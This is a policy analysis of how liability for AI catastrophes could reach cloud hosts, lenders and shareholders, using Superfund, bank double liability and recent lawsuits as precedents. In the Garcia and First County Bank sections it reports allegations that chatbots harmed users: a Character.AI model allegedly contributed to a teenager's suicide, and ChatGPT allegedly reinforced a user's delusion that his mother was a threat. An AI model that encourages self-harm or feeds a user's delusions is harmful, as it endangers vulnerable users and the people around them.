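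Bhagavatula, Brown and Murphy describe the disputes between insurers and policyholders in *Estimation of Liabilities Due to Inactive Hazardous Waste Sites*. Murphy, a lawyer, had represented policyholders. The policies covered "damages", and insurers argued that this did not include the cost of obeying a cleanup order. Most courts disagreed. The damage also had to happen while the policy was in force, which is hard to establish when a drum leaks slowly for 20 years and the company has changed insurers several times.

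The biggest dispute was over an exclusion, added by insurers in about 1970, that removed cover for pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Insurers said this phrase meant an abrupt event, such as an explosion, while policyholders said it meant any release they had not expected, however slow. Courts split fairly evenly, so the result could depend on which state's law applied, and the parties also disputed which state's law applied.

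Thirteen insurers had nearly 50,000 pollution claims open in 1990 and were fighting 1,962 lawsuits with their own customers, according to GAO's *Pollution Claims Experience of Property/Casualty Insurers* (1991). Ten of them spent $158 million in 1989 on such lawsuits and on defending customers against other people's claims. GAO's *Superfund Pollution Claims* (1992) reported that 13 insurers paid $144 million in Superfund claims over the five years from 1987 to 1991. The two amounts are only roughly comparable because the legal spending also covered pollution outside Superfund.

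RAND's figure of 88 percent overstates the share of insurers' spending that would eventually go to transaction costs, because it includes claims on which insurers had paid lawyers but not yet the customer. For closed claims, the share was 69 percent.

The companies had good reason to sue their insurers. Those in RAND's survey spent about 1 percent of their Superfund spending on disputes with insurers and recovered more than six times as much. But only 12 percent of the companies with significant spending recovered anything, and insurers reimbursed 8 percent of total spending.

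By the mid-1980s most insurers had stopped selling new pollution cover in response, and from about 1985 their general policies excluded almost all pollution claims. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) found only one insurer actively marketing pollution insurance, and its cover was limited to about $12.5 million a year, less than half the average cost of cleaning up a single Superfund site. Insurers would have lost money on old policies anyway once Congress made polluters liable for past dumping, but uncertainty about how courts would read new policies gave them another reason to stop selling them.

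Insurers also had little idea how much they would owe. In 1994 the insurance rating company A.M. Best expected environmental claims to cost US insurers $255 billion, with a range of $50 billion to $608 billion. Thirty years later, AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Decline Along with Incurred Losses* put the total at $46 billion, below the low end of that range. Insurers still recorded another $400 million of environmental losses in 2024, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five-year high with a surge to $1.5bn*.

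### Whether lender liability cut off credit

Bankers said that the broad *Fleet Factors* test for lender liability would stop them from lending. A month after the ruling, they warned that gas stations, plant nurseries and small factories would find loans more expensive or impossible to get, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts*. Sellinger and Chapman (1991), in *EPA's Proposed Rule on Lender Liability Under CERCLA*, repeated a list of businesses, from car repair shops to cattle ranches, that the American Bankers Association had given the Senate. One bank's chief executive testified that a cleanup might bankrupt the bank even though it had never foreclosed on the property.

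The association also surveyed its industry. American Banker's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reported preliminary results in which 63 percent of 7,041 responding lenders had rejected loan applications because they feared hazardous waste. This shows that the fear was widespread but not how much lending it prevented, because a bank that had rejected one application counted the same as a bank that had rejected many. The association was also asking Congress for an exemption at the time.

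Banks would have rejected some of these loans even if they had faced no risk of liability, because contaminated land is poor security. Many banks were also failing in 1990 and 1991, and credit was tight for businesses of every kind. But the survey missed anyone who never applied. A Security Pacific executive told Congress that potential borrowers heard about the refusals and did not ask for loans.

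Evidence from borrowers suggests a smaller effect. In one survey of businesses, manufacturers with higher environmental risks were less likely to get the full amount they wanted from banks. But only about one in five of the firms that considered environmental liability a barrier to raising money said a lender had turned them down for environmental reasons.

Production at the plants Bellon studied hardly changed after the 1996 Act, which also suggests that lenders had not been refusing many loans. This is the best available measurement, but it covers manufacturing plants, not the gas stations and dry cleaners that bankers worried about. Those small businesses may have lost more credit, because a bank earns too little on a small loan to pay for a thorough inspection.

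Few lenders had to pay for a cleanup, and even the *Fleet Factors* bill was under $400,000. But lenders had reason to worry about the rare exception, because their liability could exceed the loan.

### Whether liability kept land off the market

In theory, liability need not stop anyone from selling polluted land, because the price can fall. If a site would be worth $10 million clean and the cleanup costs $4 million, a buyer who expects to pay for it should offer $6 million. The seller loses money, but the land still goes to whoever can make the best use of it.

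*The Effect of Joint and Several Liability under Superfund on Brownfields* (Chang and Sigman, 2007) explains why a lower price may not be enough to sell a contaminated site. A sale adds a second liable party without releasing the first, so the government can expect to recover more from the buyer and seller together than from the seller alone. If the land is worth $1 million more to the buyer than to the seller, but a sale would raise their combined expected cleanup bill by $1.5 million, no price makes both better off. The owner then keeps the site and may leave it empty.

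Sigman tested this by comparing industrial land in US cities whose states had different liability rules. Joint and several liability, which makes each party answerable for the whole cleanup, lowered land prices and raised vacancy rates in central cities. Strict liability, which holds companies liable even without fault, had no clear effect on either. So the damage to redevelopment seems to have come from joint and several liability. The study measures only the effect of state laws, because the federal law applied in every city, leaving none for comparison.

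### The cost of looking backwards

Much of Superfund's liability could not have prevented any pollution. The Budget Office estimated that 70 percent of it arose from acts before 1981, when companies could not yet respond to the law. Making a company pay in 1990 for what it dumped in 1970 raises money, but it can encourage care only if companies come to expect future laws to cover past acts too. The estimate is rough because it relies on a survey of EPA's site managers and on detailed waste records from just 15 sites.

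Congress considered ending liability for these older acts. Acton (1995) calculated in a second testimony, *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980*, that this could save $500 million to $600 million a year in transaction costs, about half the total. Companies would have remained liable for dumping that was illegal at the time, and EPA's managers thought illegal acts had definitely or probably contributed to the contamination at 35 percent of sites. The saving could shrink or disappear if companies and EPA argued about what had been legal in 1965.

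Without retroactive liability, transaction costs would therefore have fallen by around half at most, even though only 30 percent of the liability would have remained. At a site with both old and new waste, for instance, EPA would still have had to collect evidence that could stand up in court, and companies would still have had to negotiate with EPA.

Superfund might have worked better if it had not applied to past conduct, because companies would have known to keep records. In GAO's survey, good information on who had sent what waste was available at only 170 of 570 sites with large legal bills, and 72 percent of companies said such information cut their legal costs moderately or greatly. An AI liability law could avoid this problem by covering only future conduct. A developer and its cloud host could also agree in their contract how to divide any damages. They would still have to argue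 with victims, and perhaps with each other, about what caused the accident.

The number of parties also raised costs. Contribution claims were common, and 71 percent of the corporations GAO studied had sued another company over a Superfund site or been sued by one. Most of these defendants contributed little. In RAND's survey, 7 percent of the companies accounted for 77 percent of the spending, and about a third had spent less than $1,000 each. Superfund allows EPA to settle early with parties responsible for very little waste, but excluding them from the start would have cost the program little money and avoided cases in which most of a company's spending went to lawyers.

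### What the liability system paid for

But liable companies also did most of the major cleanup work. In each of the three years before Acton's April 1995 testimony, they carried out 72 to 74 percent of detailed cleanup designs and of the cleanups themselves. They also did about half of the initial site studies and a quarter to a third of the smaller, simpler cleanups. By September 1994, they had agreed to do work that EPA officially valued at $10.2 billion and had repaid the government another $900 million.

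The Budget Office estimated that the companies' work would have cost the government $2 billion a year. Superfund's federal budget for 1995 was $1.4 billion, so without liability the government would have had to more than double its spending or clean up fewer sites.

Even so, cleanup was slow. At the end of 1991, work was complete at 80 of the 1,275 sites on EPA's priority list. Critics blamed lawsuits, but Dixon and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much delay the liability system caused. Ending liability for older waste could have slowed cleanup further by leaving taxpayers to fill a funding gap that the Budget Office estimated at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

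The country as a whole saved only about $300 million a year of the $2 billion, based on the Budget Office's assumption that private companies could do the same work for 13 percent less. The rest was spending shifted to companies, which paid for the cleanups instead. Transaction costs were about $1.2 billion a year, so liability was worthwhile only if its other benefits made up the remaining $900 million. Those benefits were preventing new pollution, encouraging voluntary cleanup, and avoiding the economic cost of higher taxes. Pollution rose when Congress and the courts later narrowed liability, which suggests that liability had prevented some of it, but neither RAND nor the Budget Office put a dollar value on that benefit.

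## Compute providers and cloud hosts

A cloud host can measure how much computing power a developer uses far more easily than it can judge whether the developer's model is safe. It knows how many chips the developer rents and for how long, and it can switch them off, but it usually cannot read the training data or the prompts sent to the finished model. This limits how much holding the host liable could make a developer more careful.

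### What a host can observe and control

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six companies. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the host have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
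| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work runs less efficiently |
| How hard each chip is working | Some hosts do | Partly, but the work runs less efficiently |
| Code and data | Normally no | The host has nothing to check |

These records let a host estimate the size of a job by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of their capacity in use and the running time. For example, 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 10^26 operations if they run at 34 percent of capacity for 90 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as its reporting threshold for training runs.

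A host can also often tell what kind of job a customer is running. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate, with little outside traffic. In one set of tests on more than 3,000 jobs, software identified AI workloads of ten designs with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and at that accuracy a host would still mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs it checked.

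The host cannot learn from any of this whether a model could help someone design a virus, or whether the developer tested for that. Confidential computing might eventually help. The chip runs code in a sealed area that the host cannot read and produces a proof of what it ran, so a developer could show that it had run a particular safety test without revealing its model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

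A host has more power to stop a customer than to supervise one. It can write safety conditions into its contracts, report a customer to the government, slow the customer's work or close the account. Stopping a single dangerous model is harder because the host would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it. If a developer serves hospitals and banks from the same account, the host may have to cut off all of them to stop the model.

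### Landlords and partners

These limits apply mainly to a host that only rents out machines for customers to use as they like. Some hosts work more closely with developers, such as Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. A host that does this runs the software that receives the prompts, so it can filter them and, if its contracts allow, keep records. It might also design chips or a data center around one developer's models. The same company can work closely with one developer and only rent machines to another, so a law would have to treat each contract separately.

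Chip designers are usually further removed from the harm than cloud hosts. When Nvidia sells a chip outright, it has no bills or usage records to check afterwards and normally cannot switch the chip off. Its position resembles Shell's in *Burlington Northern*, where the Supreme Court refused to hold Shell liable for spills by a customer it supplied.

### The claims against Google in *Garcia*

The closest US precedent on a cloud host's liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case the parties settled in January 2026. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. According to her complaint, the founders of Character Technologies had earlier built a chatbot at Google, which refused to release it for safety reasons. They left in 2021. Google began supplying their new company with chips and cloud services in 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to license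 the company's model for $2.7 billion and rehired the founders.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed two kinds of claim against Google to proceed. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

One of Garcia's claims was that Google was liable as a component maker because it had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology to the app, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". The judge found this alleged involvement sufficient, but said it would not be enough that Character had used technology similar to what Google had published. The judge contrasted Google's alleged involvement with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but was not liable for their integration.

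Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His reading of the ruling is generous, because Google had allegedly supplied much more than infrastructure. Google denied making any part of the app.

The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services do not count as substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used like any other customer. The Florida judge treated Google's cloud service differently because it was available only to sophisticated customers and Google had tailored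 it to Character's needs. Google's internal research into the dangers of its earlier chatbot made it plausible that Google knew Character's product was defective.

Later evidence could have changed both findings. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character had fixed the problems after 2021. Google's evidence might also have shown different facts about the cloud service.

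Google and Character.AI's founders were part of the settlement, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing that Duffy reported on for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies did not disclose the terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

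Under the actual-knowledge rule, a cloud host that inspects its customers closely may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. The same problem appears in earlier cases the Florida judge cited, in which banks that ignored warning signs of fraud were not liable for helping the fraudster, but a bank whose own investigators had examined the accounts could be.

### Storing a model and selling access to it

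A host may also store a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If someone steals the weights and uses the model to kill people, product liability probably does not apply to the host. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability covers only harm from products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed, and storing weights or moving them to another site does not count as distribution. Ramakrishnan's examples involve developers, but the reasoning applies equally to hosts.

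Victims could still sue the host for negligence. The Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that an organization that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. A court might treat the weights of a very dangerous model the same way, although courts sometimes refuse to make one party pay for another's crime. Hosts already protect their buildings and networks well enough to stop most opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues considered these measures almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a government.

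A host that sells access to someone else's model looks more like a retailer, and product liability can apply to every company in the commercial chain of distribution. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a case about a product sold on Amazon's marketplace, a California appeals court gave three reasons for extending liability to such companies. The company may be able to press the manufacturer to make the product safe, it may be the only one available for the victim to sue, and it can spread the cost. All three would apply to a cloud host that resold a model whose developer had since gone bankrupt, if the court accepted that the model was a product.

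*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a public register of who controls each layer of an AI system, including the computing layer. Whoever controlled the layer that failed would be liable. A host would be liable if it let thieves steal a model, but not if its machines correctly ran a dangerous one, so the rule would do little for victims of a developer that could not pay. It would also require working out which layer had failed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices.

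### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must check who their customers are, and the Biden administration tried to apply the same idea to computing power. In a 2023 order, it told cloud hosts to identify foreign customers who trained very large models and report them to the Commerce Department. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required hosts to verify the identity of all foreign customers. A presidential advisory committee had already criticized this broader check as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to US cloud companies.

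The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An order Trump had signed in January 2021 also called for identity checks on foreign customers, but the proposed reporting of training runs was based only on Biden's order.

Even in full force, the rule would have had little effect on the largest US developers because it covered only foreign customers. Amazon, for example, would not have had to report anything about Anthropic. The government could have ordered a host to restrict access only where foreign customers had already shown a pattern of malicious cyber activity, so it could not have used the rule to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

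### Full joint and several liability

A government could make hosts pay by holding them jointly and severally liable for any harm a developer's model causes. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets rents $20 billion of computing power a year from one host. Each year, the developer's model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, or 0.1 percent with better safeguards. After a disaster, victims would collect $200 billion from the developer and $800 billion from the host. The host's contribution claim would be worthless because the developer would have no money left.

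The host would pass this risk on through its price. It would expect to lose $1.6 billion a year if the developer lacked the safeguards and $800 million if it had them, so it would add 8 percent to the bill in the first case and 4 percent in the second. Adopting the safeguards would save the developer $800 million in fees and $200 million in its own expected damages, for a total of $1 billion, which equals the safeguards' value to society. Without the host's liability, the developer would refuse any safeguards that cost more than $200 million.

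The calculation works only if the host can tell whether the safeguards are in place, which it can't learn from its billing records. It would have to require an outside audit and reserve the right to raise the price or stop service after a bad result. It might also ask the developer for collateral or insurance. If the annual risk were 1 percent, the fee would rise to $8 billion, or 40 percent of the contract, and many hosts would probably refuse the contract.

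Developers also use more than one host. A model might train on one company's machines in 2027 and cause a disaster in 2028 while running on another's. If only the second host is liable, the first has no reason to ask for safety tests before training. If both are liable, the first remains liable for a model it can no longer switch off. It would have to charge for that risk in advance, without knowing who would run the model or how carefully.

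### Liability for failing set duties

A narrower law could list what a host must do and make it liable only if it fails to do so. The host might have to identify any customer that uses enough computing power to train a frontier model, demand a certificate from an outside safety reviewer before providing that power, and cut off the customer's access when a regulator orders it to. Superfund's 2002 rules similarly protect a buyer of contaminated land from liability if it investigates the land and deals properly with leaks.

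The host would pay for the harm that its own failure caused. Suppose a regulator orders a shutdown when an AI agent has already done $50 billion of damage. The host should take an hour to comply but takes two days, and the damage reaches $300 billion. The host would owe most of the extra $250 billion. But if it had forgotten to check the identity of a well-known developer that it would have accepted anyway, the failure would have caused no harm and the host would owe nothing.

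Hosts would raise prices slightly to cover the cost of checks and staff. The main pressure on the developer would come from needing the certificate to rent enough chips. The host would only have to check that a qualified reviewer had judged the model's safety. Its records would also help investigators establish whose model had caused the harm.

The law would have to say whether a host that fulfills its duties can still be held liable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, but usually do not treat obeying it as a complete defense. Unless the law said otherwise, a host that had made every required check could still face a negligence claim. It would also need protection from its customers' lawsuits when it obeyed a shutdown order, since the order might interrupt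 thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

This design can prevent harm at a modest cost, but it provides no additional money for victims when the host has fulfilled its duties.

### A charge on computation

The government could instead charge for computation itself, regardless of fault. Hosts would charge customers a fixed amount for each hour they used an AI chip and pay the money into a compensation fund. Five million chips running all year would total 43.8 billion chip-hours, so a charge of 5 cents an hour would raise about $2.2 billion. At that rate, it would take 91 years to collect $200 billion, and the fund would need to borrow or find other money if a disaster came sooner.

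The charge would be easy to collect because customers can hardly falsify the number of chips they rent. But like Superfund's taxes on oil and chemicals, it would be based on quantity, regardless of how careful the company paying it is. A developer would use somewhat less computing power, or switch to faster chips and more efficient training methods, and the resulting model could be just as dangerous.

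A discount would give developers a reason to be careful. If certified developers paid 2 cents instead of 5, one that kept a million chips running all year would save about $263 million. The government would then need a reliable way to certify safety, which would make the charge much less simple.

### How hosts and developers might respond

Hosts might protect themselves by learning less about their customers. The actual-knowledge rule in *Garcia* already encourages this. Full liability does not, because an ignorant host would pay as much as a well-informed one and would be less able to avoid the loss. Set duties address this by specifying what the host must find out. Hosts would also have to keep comparable records, since a developer might split a training run among several of them to stay below the threshold. Measuring how fast a customer computes, as well as how much, would make such splitting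 easier to detect.

A more serious concern is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft train models that compete with those of their own customers. A host could use safety as an excuse to overcharge a rival, delay its access to chips or learn its secrets. Heim and colleagues expected rules for hosts to have only a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply to few companies. But they were considering record-keeping and verification, and a host that might owe hundreds of billions of dollars in damages could justify a high price much more easily. Outside auditors and published conditions that also applied to the host's own models would reduce the danger. Fixed duties would also leave the host less to decide.

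Small customers could also lose service because of the cost of safety reviews. If a review costs $200,000, no host will carry one out for a customer that spends $50,000 a year. Heim and colleagues propose checking only customers that use enough computing power for frontier AI, which would spare small ones. But a criminal who had stolen a finished model could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, so a threshold based on training would miss that criminal.

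Developers could also move their work abroad. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Moving would be slow, because a developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and enough electricity to run them. A country could also apply its rules to any model sold to customers there, wherever the data center was.

Developers could escape more effectively by building their own data centers. The government could still impose set duties and a charge on computation if companies had to report their own use. But joint and several liability would add nothing, because the developer and the host would be the same company, as Google already is when it runs Gemini on its own machines. If host liability made renting much more expensive, more developers would build their own data centers, and victims would lose the second payer the law was meant to provide.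 A host could also put its riskiest data centers in a subsidiary with few assets, as chemical companies may have done with their plants, unless the law made the parent liable or required the subsidiary to hold enough money to pay claims.

Many developers would object to inspection, especially by a competitor. Cloud contracts generally forbid the host from looking at customer data except to keep its machines working or obey the law, and Heim and colleagues consider routine access to code and data unacceptable. An auditor independent of both companies could inspect the model and tell the host only whether it passed. Confidential computing might later replace some of these inspections.

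### Which cloud contracts would make a host liable

Superfund's two tests for lenders would give very different results for cloud hosts. The "capacity to influence" test comes from *Fleet Factors*, and the 1996 Act replaced it with a test closer to whether the lender actually ran the business. The table applies both tests to harm that a developer's model causes.

| What the compute provider does | Could it influence safety? | Does it actually run the model? |
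|---|---|---|
| Sells chips outright | Usually no | No |
| Rents machines and can suspend the customer | Yes | No |
| Requires an outside safety audit | Yes | No |
| Designs a data center around the developer's models | Yes | No, unless it also makes safety decisions |
| Sells access to the model and controls its filters | Yes | Yes |
| Sends engineers to take over safety monitoring | Yes | Yes |

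The first test would cover almost every cloud host, even one that only rented out machines and knew nothing about the model. The *Fleet Factors* court also required some involvement in the borrower's finances, so ordinary contract rights might not have met the original test. A bank could reduce its risk by giving up its powers over a borrower, but a host that removed audits and safety conditions from its contracts would still own the machines and be able to switch them off. It would lose useful information and remain liable.

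The second test would let a landlord demand audits and suspend dangerous customers without becoming liable for everything those customers did. It would cover partners that serve the model themselves, who can also see more than other hosts. Some partners would respond by handing the filters back to the developer, even if the partners could run them better. A law could discourage this by making any host that sells access to a model responsible for filtering it, whoever operates the filters. Landlords would then have only the set duties, which require little more than they can already see and do.

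## Investors, lenders and buyers of a failed developer

Investors and lenders put up much of a developer's money. If a catastrophe bankrupts the developer, its shareholders lose their investment, its lenders may lose their loans, and another company may buy its model. Normally none of them owes the victims anything more.

### Why shareholders can lose only their investment

Limited liability makes it easy for strangers to own a company together. A teacher can buy $1,000 of Anthropic shares without studying its safety tests or finding out how rich the other shareholders are, because $1,000 is the most the teacher can lose. If every shareholder were liable for all the company's debts, creditors would pursue the richest first. The same share would then be worth less to a billionaire than to a teacher, and shares would be harder to trade.

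Limited liability also lets shareholders keep the profits of a dangerous activity while strangers bear part of the losses. A bank that lends to a thinly funded company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee, but someone killed in an AI-assisted attack had no chance to bargain with the developer. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) therefore proposed keeping limited liability for contract debts and ending it for torts.

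Critics of such proposals point out that few listed companies have gone bankrupt because of tort claims. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that victims often settle for no more than the company has. If a company with $3 billion of assets causes $10 billion of damage, the victims may accept $2.5 billion, and the company survives. Asbestos claims did bankrupt eleven major companies between 1982 and 1991, including Johns-Manville. It put $1.7 billion into a trust for victims, but the trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

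### Paying in proportion to shares

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, shareholders would pay the damages that the company could not, each in proportion to its holding. Suppose a developer owes victims $100 billion more than it has. An investor with 10 percent of the shares would owe $10 billion, in addition to losing the shares. If the owners of another 30 percent could not pay, the victims would receive $70 billion of the $100 billion, and the investor would still owe $10 billion. Under joint and several liability, the investor might have to pay the whole $100 billion.

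Small shareholders would owe little in this example. If the developer was worth $1.8 trillion before the disaster, the shortfall is 5.6 cents per dollar of shares, and the teacher would owe $56. With a $10 trillion shortfall, the teacher would owe about $5,600. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that a judgment would seldom exceed a listed company's value by more than five times, but a judgment for an engineered pandemic could do so even if the developer were as valuable as Anthropic.

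Shares change hands every day, so the law must also set the date that determines which shareholders pay. If it chose the day of the court's judgment, shareholders would sell long before then. The day of the accident is hard to identify when a thief copies a model in one year and someone uses it in the next. Hansmann and Kraakman would use the earliest of three dates: when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. People who bought shares later would owe nothing for that disaster, so trading could resume. But a developer could delay the second date by choosing not to investigate a suspected theft, which would give its shareholders more time to sell.

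### Could victims collect, and would anyone still invest?

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that collecting from shareholders is feasible even when a company has millions of them, because institutions and wealthy people own most shares and bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people. The court could add its costs to the bill of anyone who refused to pay. Liability would also pass through holding companies to their owners, so an investor could not escape it by putting its shares in a shell company.

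Foreign shareholders would be harder to reach. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, is Japanese, and a Japanese court might not enforce a US judgment based on a rule that Japan had not adopted. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that even within the United States, state courts would often lack power over shareholders in other states, so Congress would have to adopt the rule. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that a country could require foreign companies to carry insurance or post a bond before doing business there.

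Shares might also move to people who cannot be made to pay. Joseph Grundfest, a former securities regulator, argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors beyond the reach of US courts would buy the shares of risky companies, while other investors would use financial contracts to get similar returns without owning the shares. A company could also replace most of its shares with debt and leave the rest to a few owners with few other assets.

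Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that owners with modest fortunes could take over an industry like chemicals. A chemical plant is specialized and makes poor collateral, so its owner has to put in a lot of money. They worried more about oil tankers, which lenders will finance because another company can easily use them. AI chips are more like tankers, because a developer can rent them or borrow against them. A few owners with modest fortunes could therefore run a dangerous AI company mostly on other people's money. For tankers, Hansmann and Kraakman recommended safety regulation, compulsory insurance or joint liability for the oil companies that hired the ships. For AI, the equivalent of joint liability would be to make the cloud host liable as well.

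The rule would also make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, because investors would demand compensation for the risk. For example, a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $5 trillion shortfall would cost shareholders an average of $5 billion a year. That is about 0.3 percent of the value of a developer worth $1.8 trillion, but 25 percent of the value of one worth $20 billion, which few investors would accept. Hansmann and Kraakman would not regret the loss of the smaller company, since it could stay in business only by making outsiders bear its risks. But the rule could also close small developers whose work is useful but earns them little.

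Shareholder liability can serve a purpose even though most shareholders have no say in how a company treats risk. They already lose their shares when a judgment bankrupts the company, and few people think that loss is pointless. Share prices would fall if investors learned that a developer had skipped safety tests, which would give managers whose pay depends on the share price a reason to do the tests.

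### When bank shareholders owed more than their stake

Shareholders in US banks faced a milder version of this rule for about 70 years. Under double liability, a shareholder whose stock had a face value of $100 could lose the stock and owe another $100 if the bank failed. Federal law applied double liability to every national bank from 1863. By 1930, 34 states had also applied it to the banks they chartered, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Ten states had ordinary limited liability, Colorado had triple liability and California had unlimited liability.

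*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into distress than banks whose shareholders could lose more than they had invested. The result held after the study used national banks to account for differences between state economies. National bank shareholders faced the same rule in every state, so a weaker state economy would have hurt those banks too.

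In an earlier study, *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), Richard Grossman found that double liability reduced risk-taking in calmer times but did not help when banks were failing across the country. Aldunate and colleagues reached a different conclusion about crises, and their result deserves more weight for the Depression because they matched nearby banks more closely. Both studies support the idea that shareholders behave more cautiously when they have more to lose.

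Receivers of failed national banks recovered about half of what they demanded from shareholders, according to Macey and Miller's *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992). Many of these shareholders were local and easy to find, but they had often lost money in the same slump that caused the bank to fail. An AI catastrophe could similarly reduce the wealth of the shareholders who had to pay for it.

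The banking evidence also concerns much smaller risks. A bank's shareholders knew the most they could owe, and they often managed the bank or knew the people who did. Someone with a few Anthropic shares has neither advantage. Bank depositors could also withdraw their money if they became nervous. Double liability may have made depositors less watchful, which would have offset some of its benefit. That would not happen with AI, because most potential victims have nothing to withdraw and no way to monitor a developer.

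California is a closer parallel. From 1849 to 1931, shareholders there were liable for a proportional share of their corporation's debts, with no cap. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the state's industry grew anyway. They accept that this proves only that companies can survive under such a rule, because large tort claims were rare at the time and nobody has measured whether the rule made companies safer.

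### Cloud partners that own part of a developer

Some shareholders have much more influence than others. Microsoft, for example, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganization. With that stake, it would owe about $27 billion of a $100 billion shortfall under the proportional rule.

Mendelson argues that proportional liability is too weak for a controlling shareholder, which can gain more from a risky decision than its stake suggests. A cloud partner, for instance, also profits from the computing power it sells. Suppose a hasty release would earn a developer $1 billion and earn its 10 percent owner another $600 million in cloud profits, but would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion shortfall. The expected cost to victims is $2 billion, more than the combined gain of $1.6 billion. Ignoring any fall in the value of its shares, the partner would still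 favor the release, because it would gain $700 million and expect to owe only $200 million. The other owners would oppose it, because they would gain $900 million and expect to owe $1.8 billion.

Mendelson would make a shareholder who could control the company pay the whole shortfall. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, prefers to hold liable whoever actually controlled the company when it did wrong, including people who own no shares, which would usually let victims bring one lawsuit instead of thousands.

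The *Bestfoods* ruling is narrower than either proposal. It made a parent company directly liable only if the parent managed the operations that caused the pollution. At an AI developer, the equivalent operations would be safety testing, safeguards and release decisions. The table compares the rules for a $100 billion shortfall.

| Shareholder | *Bestfoods* applied to AI | Proportional liability | Liability for capacity to control |
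|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund with 0.1% | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing |
| Cloud partner with 10% and no say in releases | Nothing | $10 billion | Probably nothing |
| Cloud partner with 10% that can veto releases | Depends on how it used the veto | $10 billion | Possibly $100 billion |
| Founder with 2% of shares but most of the votes | Liable if the founder managed safety | $2 billion | $100 billion |
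| Parent company that leaves safety to its subsidiary | Nothing | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Few founders could pay $100 billion, so the rule based on control can leave victims without full compensation if the person in control is much poorer than the other shareholders.

### The claim against Microsoft in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit in California may show how far a cloud partner is liable for its part in releasing a model. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusion that his mother was a threat. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that Microsoft approved a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024 although it knew that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. Twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors are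 also defendants. An OpenAI spokesperson told Courthouse News that the company would review the filings.

Microsoft said in 2023 that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed the most capable models before release. If Microsoft approved this release, it did more than a passive shareholder would. US negligence law can make a company liable when it takes on a safety task for someone else, performs it carelessly, and so increases the danger or leads others to rely on it. A plaintiff would still have to prove that Microsoft's review was careless and that a better one would have prevented the death.

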